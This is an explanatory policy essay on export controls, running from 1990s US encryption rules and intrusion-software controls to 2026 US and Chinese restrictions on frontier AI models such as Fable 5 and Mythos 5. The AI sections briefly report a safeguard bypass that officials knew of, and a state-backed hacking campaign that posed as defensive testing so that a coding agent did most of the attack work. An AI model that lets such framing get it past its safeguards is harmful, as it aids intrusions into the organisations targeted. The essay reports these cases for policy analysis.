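Officials decided whether a product was "retail" based on how widely and by what means it was sold, what it did, and how much support buyers needed. A company could ship to private customers 30 days after submitting a complete request, unless the bureau told it otherwise. Anyone publishing source code online had only to send the bureau a copy or the web address. The rule also settled that posting source code where anybody could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2000) announced that foreign employees of US computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States.

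In July 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration relaxed its controls further for the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia. It removed the 30-day wait for exports to them and stopped treating their governments differently from private customers.

### Why the government changed its mind

In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau describe the relaxation of the controls as "virtually complete capitulation". They think the most conspicuous cause was the internet, which created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore and made software harder to control. They had a stake in the issue, since both worked for Sun Microsystems and the Commerce Department had held up the company's plan to sell Russian encryption software. But the order in which the government relaxed the rules supports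 their explanation. It first made exceptions for banks, then for insurers, health organisations and online merchants, all of which needed to send money or private records over open networks.

Industry used forecasts of lost sales to argue for relaxing the controls. A newspaper brief reproduced in *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996) reported that US companies could lose up to 30 percent of an expected $200 billion in computer system sales in 2000. The forecast came from a study sponsored by thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, through the Computer Systems Policy Project. Losses that large would have required customers to reject whole computer systems because of weak encryption. In the same month, the Commerce Department and the NSA found that customers mostly kept buying American software anyway.

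In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, estimated that the White House's encryption policy would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) reports that the study's main author called it the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry. Neither that summary nor *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) names a sponsor for the study. The institute put the cost at $140 billion if the government also introduced key escrow, which implies that escrow would add at least $44 billion. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that requiring escrow would cost $200 million to $2 billion a year, or at most $10 billion over five years.

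Lost sales also overstate the harm to an economy, because the people and money that would have produced the exports can usually produce something else. A Congressional Research Service analysis estimated that all US export controls together had recently cost between $500 million and $14 billion. The institute's figures average $7 billion to $19 billion a year for encryption alone, but they also include savings that businesses would miss by avoiding the internet, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. The forecasts mattered politically, but they are poor evidence of what the controls cost.

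Pressure from Congress best explains how far the government went in 1999. The SAFE bill, which would have removed most of the controls, had passed five House committees and was heading for a vote when the administration announced similar changes. A Senate bill would have reversed Clinton's 1996 decision on foreign products. According to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, it would have freed from the controls any American product no stronger than those generally available abroad. By acting first, the administration avoided a law that it could not later change on its own.

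Pressure from Congress doesn't fully explain the change. As McCullagh argued in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (1999), the five committees had approved contradictory versions of SAFE, and opponents could have blocked it in the Senate or relied on the president's threatened veto. The timing of the announcement is also weaker evidence of congressional influence than it looks. In September 1998 the White House had promised to review its policy in a year, and its *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) came exactly one year later. That promise explains the date, but not why the White House conceded so much when Attorney General Janet Reno had warned Congress about criminals' use of commercial encryption as recently as July.

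Some observers at the time also credited the courts, the Indian technology site CIOL reported. But Bernstein's first victories had no comparable effect on policy, and his appeal victory in May 1999 covered only source code, so it cannot explain why companies gained the right to export finished products. It may well explain why the January rule exempted published source code, an exemption Commerce Secretary William Daley had not mentioned when he outlined the plan in September. Diffie and Landau write that the government was delighted to avoid a Supreme Court ruling on the controls. The bureau said instead that it wanted to take account of open-source development, in which programmers share their code freely. The two reasons are compatible, since controls designed for packaged products from a single company worked badly on code written by volunteers in many countries.

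Foreign competition had little effect for most of the decade. Surveys had listed hundreds of foreign products, but Clinton's 1996 order told officials that they need not take them into account. The actions of foreign governments mattered more. Diffie and Landau consider the Wassenaar agreement of 1998 a coup for the United States, because it seemed likely to bring other countries' rules closer to American ones. But then Europeans learned more about Echelon, an American-led interception network that many of them suspected of commercial spying, and their governments became keener on strong encryption. In January 2000 the US bureau promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption, which the Union agreed to do in June. The United States matched it on 17 July to keep American companies competitive, as the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption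 Export Policy* (2000) explained.

### What the defence officials wanted

Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre rejected the idea that the White House had sacrificed national security to please industry. At the *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), he said his department had written the first draft of the new policy. The Defense Department was vulnerable because it no longer ran separate networks. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999) reported that the department had 2.1 million computers and that 95 percent of its communications used public circuits or commercial products.

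The department could already buy strong encryption at home, but it had fewer products to choose from because companies were reluctant to make separate domestic versions. Diffie and Landau add that custom products for the government cost too much. This need was real, but it does not explain the timing well, because Hamre had cited the same 95 percent in September 1998, when the government kept many of its limits.

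Hamre also had an obvious reason to present a defeat as something planned. But the final rules kept what he said the department needed, including a technical review before export and reports afterwards. The bills in Congress would have removed both. When asked why sales to foreign governments would still need licences, Daley mentioned foreign policy, while Hamre said, "Because we insisted on it."

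The agencies also expected to rely more on other methods. Hamre said they would need new tools, and the administration asked Congress to fund an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encryption. It also proposed keeping investigators' techniques secret in court. McCullagh thought this proposal might help explain the change of policy. Reno acknowledged that the new rules would lead more criminals and terrorists to use encryption, but she hoped investigators could manage with their existing legal powers.

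Diffie and Landau also suggest that the intelligence agencies lost enthusiasm for the controls. Officials had defended the controls in public by talking about criminals, and their proposals had come to suit police with a court order better than an agency searching foreign traffic in bulk. This explanation is plausible, but the NSA's deputy director was still arguing against immediate decontrol in 1999. The agencies more likely accepted a compromise that protected their main interests once Congress threatened to impose something worse.

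### What remains

The compromise kept the controls strongest where they mattered most to the NSA. The 2000 rules did not treat equipment for protecting large communications networks as retail, so selling it to foreign governments still required a licence. Diffie and Landau point out that national communications systems are the main target of American interception. Officials also continued to learn from reviews and sales reports which products were going abroad. Hamre said this information would help the agencies develop new tools.

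The government has since simplified the rules several times. In 2010 it let companies classify most ordinary products themselves instead of waiting for a review. In March 2021 it ended annual reports for most mass-market products. It also stopped requiring notice of published source code unless the code uses "non-standard cryptography", meaning unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved.

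A company exporting encryption today must still classify its product under the rules. For many business products, it can do this itself and send the government a list of them once a year, with a copy to the NSA. More sensitive items, such as equipment for large networks, code-breaking tools and unpublished source code, need a formal classification request. Companies exporting these items usually wait 30 days before shipping to customers outside a group of friendly countries, may have to report sales twice a year, and need licences for many sales to foreign governments. The definition of controlled encryption still includes the 56-bit threshold, but exceeding it no longer prevents most exports. In 2019 the government added several kinds of post-quantum cryptography to the control list.

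The controls do not cover published source code that uses standard methods. Ordinary products still need a licence for export to embargoed destinations such as Cuba, Iran or North Korea. The restricted group has changed since 2000 because the United States has removed Iraq, Libya and Sudan from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added export controls aimed at software for breaking into computers, after European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. The new control defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade a device's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then to take or change data or make a program follow outside instructions. It covered the systems used to create, operate or deliver intrusion software and the technology, including technical knowledge,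 needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

Security researchers objected that their work fit this description. To show that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of a computer. Explaining the exploit to a foreign colleague, or to the company that has to fix the flaw, could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software.

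The US Commerce Department's draft rule of May 2015 made this worse. It would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada, with few exemptions, and officials would normally have refused them for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. Google said the rule could cover emails, bug reports and even conversations between its employees, and that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. In Japan, which had already adopted the control, HP withdrew from a hacking contest that year because complying was difficult.

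The United States abandoned the draft and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the control on software that "operates" intrusion software to software that commands and controls it, which left out more defensive tools. The United States issued its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule lets companies export most of these items without a licence but generally requires one for sales to governments such as China's and Russia's.

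The researchers fared better than the critics of encryption controls had, because officials rewrote the control before the United States applied it. Fixing it still took eight years from the original agreement. A licensing requirement also did not guarantee that governments would stop sales to abusive customers. In 2015 Italy, which enforced the control, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general licence to export to many countries. It revoked the licence only in 2016, after leaked emails had exposed the company's customers.

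In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its rule, the US Commerce Department acted more directly by adding NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Officials could do this without deciding which kinds of code were dangerous or requiring researchers to apply for a licence to report a flaw.

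## How have governments restricted access to frontier AI models?

The US government first tried to restrict AI models with a general export rule, which it never enforced. In June 2026 it sent a private letter to Anthropic instead, and two of the world's most capable models went offline everywhere. That October, China proposed its own export rules, which would still let foreigners use Chinese models over the internet.

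### The rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, published on 15 January 2025, limited chip exports and added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list. A US company would have needed a licence to export a model's weights if it had trained the model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, and had not published the weights.

The rule exempted open weights. A company could have published a model's weights without a licence, but would have needed one to send the same weights privately to a customer abroad. The encryption rules of 2000 also placed lighter restrictions on published source code. The control on weights did not apply to people who only used a hosted model.

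In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". The formal repeal came in November 2026, when the Department of Commerce's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* removed the old provisions and confirmed that officials had never enforced them.

### Voluntary review and the release of Fable 5

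On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order gave security officials 60 days to devise a classified testing process to determine which models it covered. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

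A week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but it has extra safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

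### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and they take effect immediately, without public consultation. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sending Fable 5 or Mythos 5 abroad, or releasing either model to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter.

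According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Online services rarely know their users' citizenship or immigration status, and an IP address shows only a user's approximate location. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its less capable models stayed available.

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. He did not explain why he believed this. Officials told Anthropic that they knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The warning had reportedly come from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

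*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller version of the government's case, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls after it refused. He considered the weakness serious and accused Anthropic of caring more about keeping its consumer product on sale than about safety.

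Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the technique uncovered a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could detect the same flaws without any bypass. It also doubted that any developer could yet build safeguards that are impossible to bypass. It argued that recalling every model with this kind of weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

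Anthropic's comparison with other models matters because withdrawing Fable 5 would hardly hinder a foreign intelligence service that could get the same results from a model still on sale. But the company could compare only the results it had seen, and a bypass may allow more than its discoverers tried. Since the government did not publish its evidence, outsiders could not tell which side was right about the danger. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability and whether his department had tested them to the same standard. Their letter, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether Anthropic had first received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

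Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some people saw the June letter as further punishment of Anthropic, while others thought the company had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is contesting in court. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities, which fits the view that the letter was punishment but does not prove it. Two weeks later, however, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, so its concern was not confined to Anthropic.

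### Trusted partners and GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered foreign employees of both the listed organisations and Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

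Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The government may have thought it safer to give Mythos 5 to known organisations than to give Fable 5 to millions of strangers. Under the annex, a Canadian engineer at a listed company could now use Mythos 5 but an American at an unlisted company could not, even though the original letter had restricted only exports and foreign nationals.

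On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public, at the government's request. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes these partners as government-approved, whereas OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step toward wider availability within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", as Sobhan reported. Although this was a request, the government had just forced the best models of OpenAI's main competitor offline.

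### The controls are lifted

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. His letter listed three commitments that Anthropic had made:

- to look for security risks and deal with them proactively;
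- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these models and future ones;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

The detailed terms of these commitments are not public, but Anthropic publicly promised, among other things, to let the government test frontier models before release and to provide computing power for joint research. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

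Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane objected that Lutnick had set no criteria for this and had not promised the company notice, a hearing or an appeal. The first condition is very broad and could easily be met, because the new filter deals with one technique and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a general way around its safeguards.

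### What was new about the letter

The Commerce Department has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to stop companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The June letter was much broader because it covered every foreign national in the world and applied to models that had not previously been under any export restriction.

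*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal powers behind Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when a controlled item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

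One practical argument for such a broad order is that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in a third country. But the officer could also use an account in an American's name, since the letter did not forbid Americans in the United States from using the models. Anthropic's decision to shut off access for everybody happened to close that route too.

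#### The model as technology

According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In export law, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use another item. Instructions for making a controlled chip clearly fit this definition. Lutnick did not identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed to develop, produce or use.

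Rozenshtein thinks the weights would fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to fix the problem. It would have done little to prevent misuse by customers, because it would not have affected ordinary users of a hosted model.

#### Access as an export

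The letter also conflicted with the department's published position on hosted software. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely, provided it does not transfer the technology or source code. Businesses relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the letter as stretching laws about transferring technology to cover merely using a model.

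The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, was less sure that the letter restricted hosted access. Its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* noted that the letter defined the restricted export as sending or taking the model out of the United States "in any manner". Those words might cover only the transfer of a copy, in which case Anthropic read them too broadly. This is unlikely, however, because in the second letter Lutnick permitted the trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5, and they would have needed no permission if hosted access did not require a licence.

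Congress was meanwhile considering whether to give the department this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled items. Supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting, through the cloud, the computing power of chips they could not legally buy. The definitions in the bill decide whether it would also cover AI models:

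| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Appears to include finished software used online, and so hosted AI models | Only rented computing infrastructure |
| Effect on hosted models | Would probably let Commerce control foreigners' access | Would not cover someone who only sends questions to a model |

The Senate text also applies only to people and organisations connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so it would not have supported a ban on British or Canadian users. IAPS wanted the Senate bill to also cover managed services for training and running models. It suggested that if Congress extended the law to finished software, the law should spell out what the department could and could not control.

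Mayer Brown argued that the bill reflects legislators' judgement that the department needed new authority to control remote access. The bill alone is modest evidence that the department lacked this authority, since lawmakers sometimes write bills to clarify a power that an agency may already have. The three advisory opinions are stronger evidence because in them the department was interpreting its own rules.

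The four House members also asked whether the department had complied with the 2018 Act, which requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. No court ruled on any of these questions, because Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit after the controls ended.

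### US policy after June

Mayer Brown suggested that, once the department knew which capabilities worried it, it could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary category on its control list. Developers would then know in advance whether a model needed a licence.

The government has instead kept working mainly through private arrangements. The 60-day period for devising the classified tests ended in August, but the framework that Conner described was still unpublished in October. Officials have nevertheless delayed some models and rejected others, as VandeHei reported. A review that began as voluntary can therefore stop a release, even though developers cannot look up the standard their models have to meet.

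The interim rule of November 2026 did not fill this gap. Apart from repealing the diffusion rule, it mainly covers chips and the overseas data centres that use them. Unlike the Anthropic letter, it restricts Chinese companies' remote use of computing power by requiring licences for the chips themselves. The department clearly has authority over chips, so it did not need to treat remote access as an export.

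### China's Announcement No. 48

Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reported in July that China's regulators had consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas transfers of advanced technology. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed new export controls and invited comments until 15 November (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026). It also created a temporary duty to register certain exports, effective immediately.

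#### The registration duty

Companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology on the proposed list. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notifying companies. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October also need registration. To register, a company must identify the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the export's value. The requirement lasts until the revised control list takes effect.

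The new policy probably covers foreign takeovers partly because of Manus, an AI-agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion, but the Chinese government blocked the deal in April 2026. Rong (2026) argues in the Chinese magazine article *No Escape: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* that this case did much to shape the policy.

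#### The proposed thresholds

The draft covers 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power, 23 of them in AI. Some would be banned from export altogether, including technology for using AI to generate malicious code. Others would need a licence, including technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. According to Rong, large models would fall into the licensed group if they met any one of these conditions:

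- the developer used at least 10^26 operations to train the model;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights;
- its capabilities rank among the world's top ten.

A model trained on what China classes as "important data" would also need a licence, and one trained on more sensitive "core data" could not be exported. The computing threshold is the same as in the abandoned US rule. The top-ten test is less predictable, because a model could enter or leave the restricted group when another company releases a better one.

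Three Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which covers the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size threshold but ranks in the top ten. It would also be exempt because DeepSeek has already published the weights.

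A ministry spokesperson explained how the government would treat different ways of taking a restricted model overseas. The table follows *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revised Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

| Way of using or sharing the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface | Not an export |
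| The company runs it on its own cloud abroad | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Others install it on their own systems abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| The company releases it as open source in future | Eligible for an automatic licence |

Under the Chinese draft, the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. This is close to the position in the US department's old advisory opinions and nearly the opposite of what Lutnick required of Anthropic. The difference is largest for hosted models. Anyone abroad could keep sending questions to a model in China, even if its weights could not leave the country without permission.

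The ministry justified the controls partly by warning that hostile groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. It also said the measures were routine and not aimed at any country. The exemption for hosted access only partly fits the security argument. A foreign hacker could also use a hosted model, although its operator could monitor the hacker and cut off access. The exemption makes more sense if the government mainly wants to keep valuable technology under Chinese control while its companies sell services abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise described the proposals as an attempt to limit transfers of tools that matter in China's competition with the United States.

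The government was processing registrations within days. On 22 October, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported. The registration duty and the proposed automatic licences might not slow such releases much, but a company would have to notify the government before publishing a restricted model's weights, when officials could still intervene.

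## Where does the comparison between encryption and AI hold?

People compared AI with older dual-use technologies years before any government restricted a model. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) urged AI researchers to borrow from fields with more experience of dual-use risks, such as computer security. Its 26 authors included staff of OpenAI and of the EFF, which had built the machine that broke DES. They wanted researchers to explore several ideas, including "central access licensing models", in which customers use a system through a central provider, much like hosted access today.

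Critics of the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models used the software companies' old argument about foreign availability. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from Risky Business' cybersecurity newsletter, argued that restricting one company's model made little difference when free ones were catching up. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* made a related case for protecting and monitoring systems already in use instead of relying on keeping computing power from adversaries.

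In *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey explicitly compare AI with encryption. They write that the encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. The usual lesson, they add, is that export controls struggle against software that people can copy at almost no cost, and open-weight models raise the same problem.

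Export controls on encryption slowed its adoption among ordinary users, so it is too simple to say they failed, but they did not stop determined users. With AI, governments worry most about spies and criminal hackers, who are determined users, and the encryption controls worked least well against users like these.

The two technologies also differ in ways that matter for enforcement.

| | Strong encryption in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
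|---|---|---|
| Copying it | Almost free | Almost free for anyone who has the weights |
| Making an equivalent | A few skilled programmers | Hundreds of millions of dollars at first, much less later |
| How users get it | As a file | Usually as a hosted service |
| Use in security | Mainly protects | Protects and attacks |
| Measure of strength | Key length | Tests that often disagree |
| Physical chokepoint | None | Advanced chips |

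### Copying and rebuilding

Model weights are as easy to copy as any other file, but they are harder to run than PGP, which worked on a home computer. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 35 H100s to hold the model.

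The need for chips is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because users can rent them or pay a hosting company for each request. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives the cost of one long simulated cyberattack. The attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6. With open-weight Chinese models, it cost an estimated $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro).

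AI differs most from encryption in how hard it is to make an equivalent. Eric Young wrote SSLeay from public documents, but nobody could build a frontier model that way. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that training one in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. They cite an estimate that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

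However, matching an existing model gets cheaper over time. According to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Over three years, that cuts the computation by a factor of about 23, and better chips would lower the cost further.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target wants to track or limit whoever has the best model at the time, so it can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters. A government with a fixed-capability target wants to keep people from using AI to do a particular thing, such as hacking a power grid without expertise, a goal that gets harder to achieve every year.

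Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium to build. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Encryption began at this last stage, since anyone with a computer and the published method could write a strong program. AI regulators can start by watching a few places, which was never possible with encryption, but they lose this advantage over time.

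### Files and services

A company that sold encryption abroad could not take it back, whereas the developer of a hosted model can look for misuse, close accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June 2026 order as a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships". The nearest precedent is Server-Gated Cryptography, which turned on strong encryption only for approved websites, but the full-strength code was already on the user's computer.

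Control over a hosted model is far from complete. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers presented the task to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations. The hackers broke into a few of them. The group had used ordinary commercial accounts, and Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that a company can enforce nationality restrictions on such accounts. But Anthropic could still see the activity because the model ran on its own computers.

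AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can strip out the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. An open-weight release therefore closely resembles the export of encryption, while a hosted model has no good counterpart in the 1990s.

### Protection and attack

Encryption mainly protects information, although extortionists use it to lock their victims' files. A frontier model can find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it or for someone who wants to break in, and much of the work is the same. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the widely used database engine SQLite that only attackers had known about, and engineers repaired it before anyone exploited it. Ten months later, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, Google confirmed the first known case of a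 criminal using a frontier model to find a flaw and exploiting it before any defender knew of it. The flaw gave the criminal a way round a two-step login.

The case for restricting AI is stronger than the case for restricting encryption, because a model can do damage itself, whereas encryption usually only hides what people do. But a badly aimed restriction also does more harm with AI. A German bank that could not buy strong encryption from Netscape could buy it from Brokat, while a bank that loses access to the best closed models will have only weaker ones when attackers get something better.

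### Measuring strength

Key length was an imperfect measure of strength, as the TETRA radio cipher TEA1 showed. But officials could base a rule on it, and experts could estimate years ahead when computers would be fast enough to break a key of a given length.

The closest equivalents for AI are the amount of computation used in training and the number of parameters. The abandoned US rule of 2025 used computation, and China's draft uses both. These measures are easy to state but are poor guides to what a model can do. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, matched a leading closed model from five months earlier on AISI's short hacking tasks. In a long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

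Testing the capability directly is better, but the results depend on how long the model may work, what software surrounds it and whether its safeguards are on. Progress is also uneven. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately open route. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. An official who had set a limit by testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have had little warning of the newer models' success.

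A model can also become more dangerous after officials have tested it. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. By contrast, export-grade encryption only became easier to break as computers improved.

### Chips and the rule on remote computing

Strong encryption ran on ordinary computers, so there was no scarce equipment to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, "a physical bottleneck". Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for AI. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of these chips and the equipment for making them. It later extended the restrictions to countries from which chips might be passed on to China.

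A Chinese company can get round these rules by buying chips through an intermediary in another country, or by renting chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses both methods (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The rule targets intermediaries by adding licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States. It targets renting by requiring a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Data centres that already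 provided this much computing power had 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that operate as a single network count together. The limit is less than 1 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster, so a company that stayed below it could hardly train a frontier model in one place.

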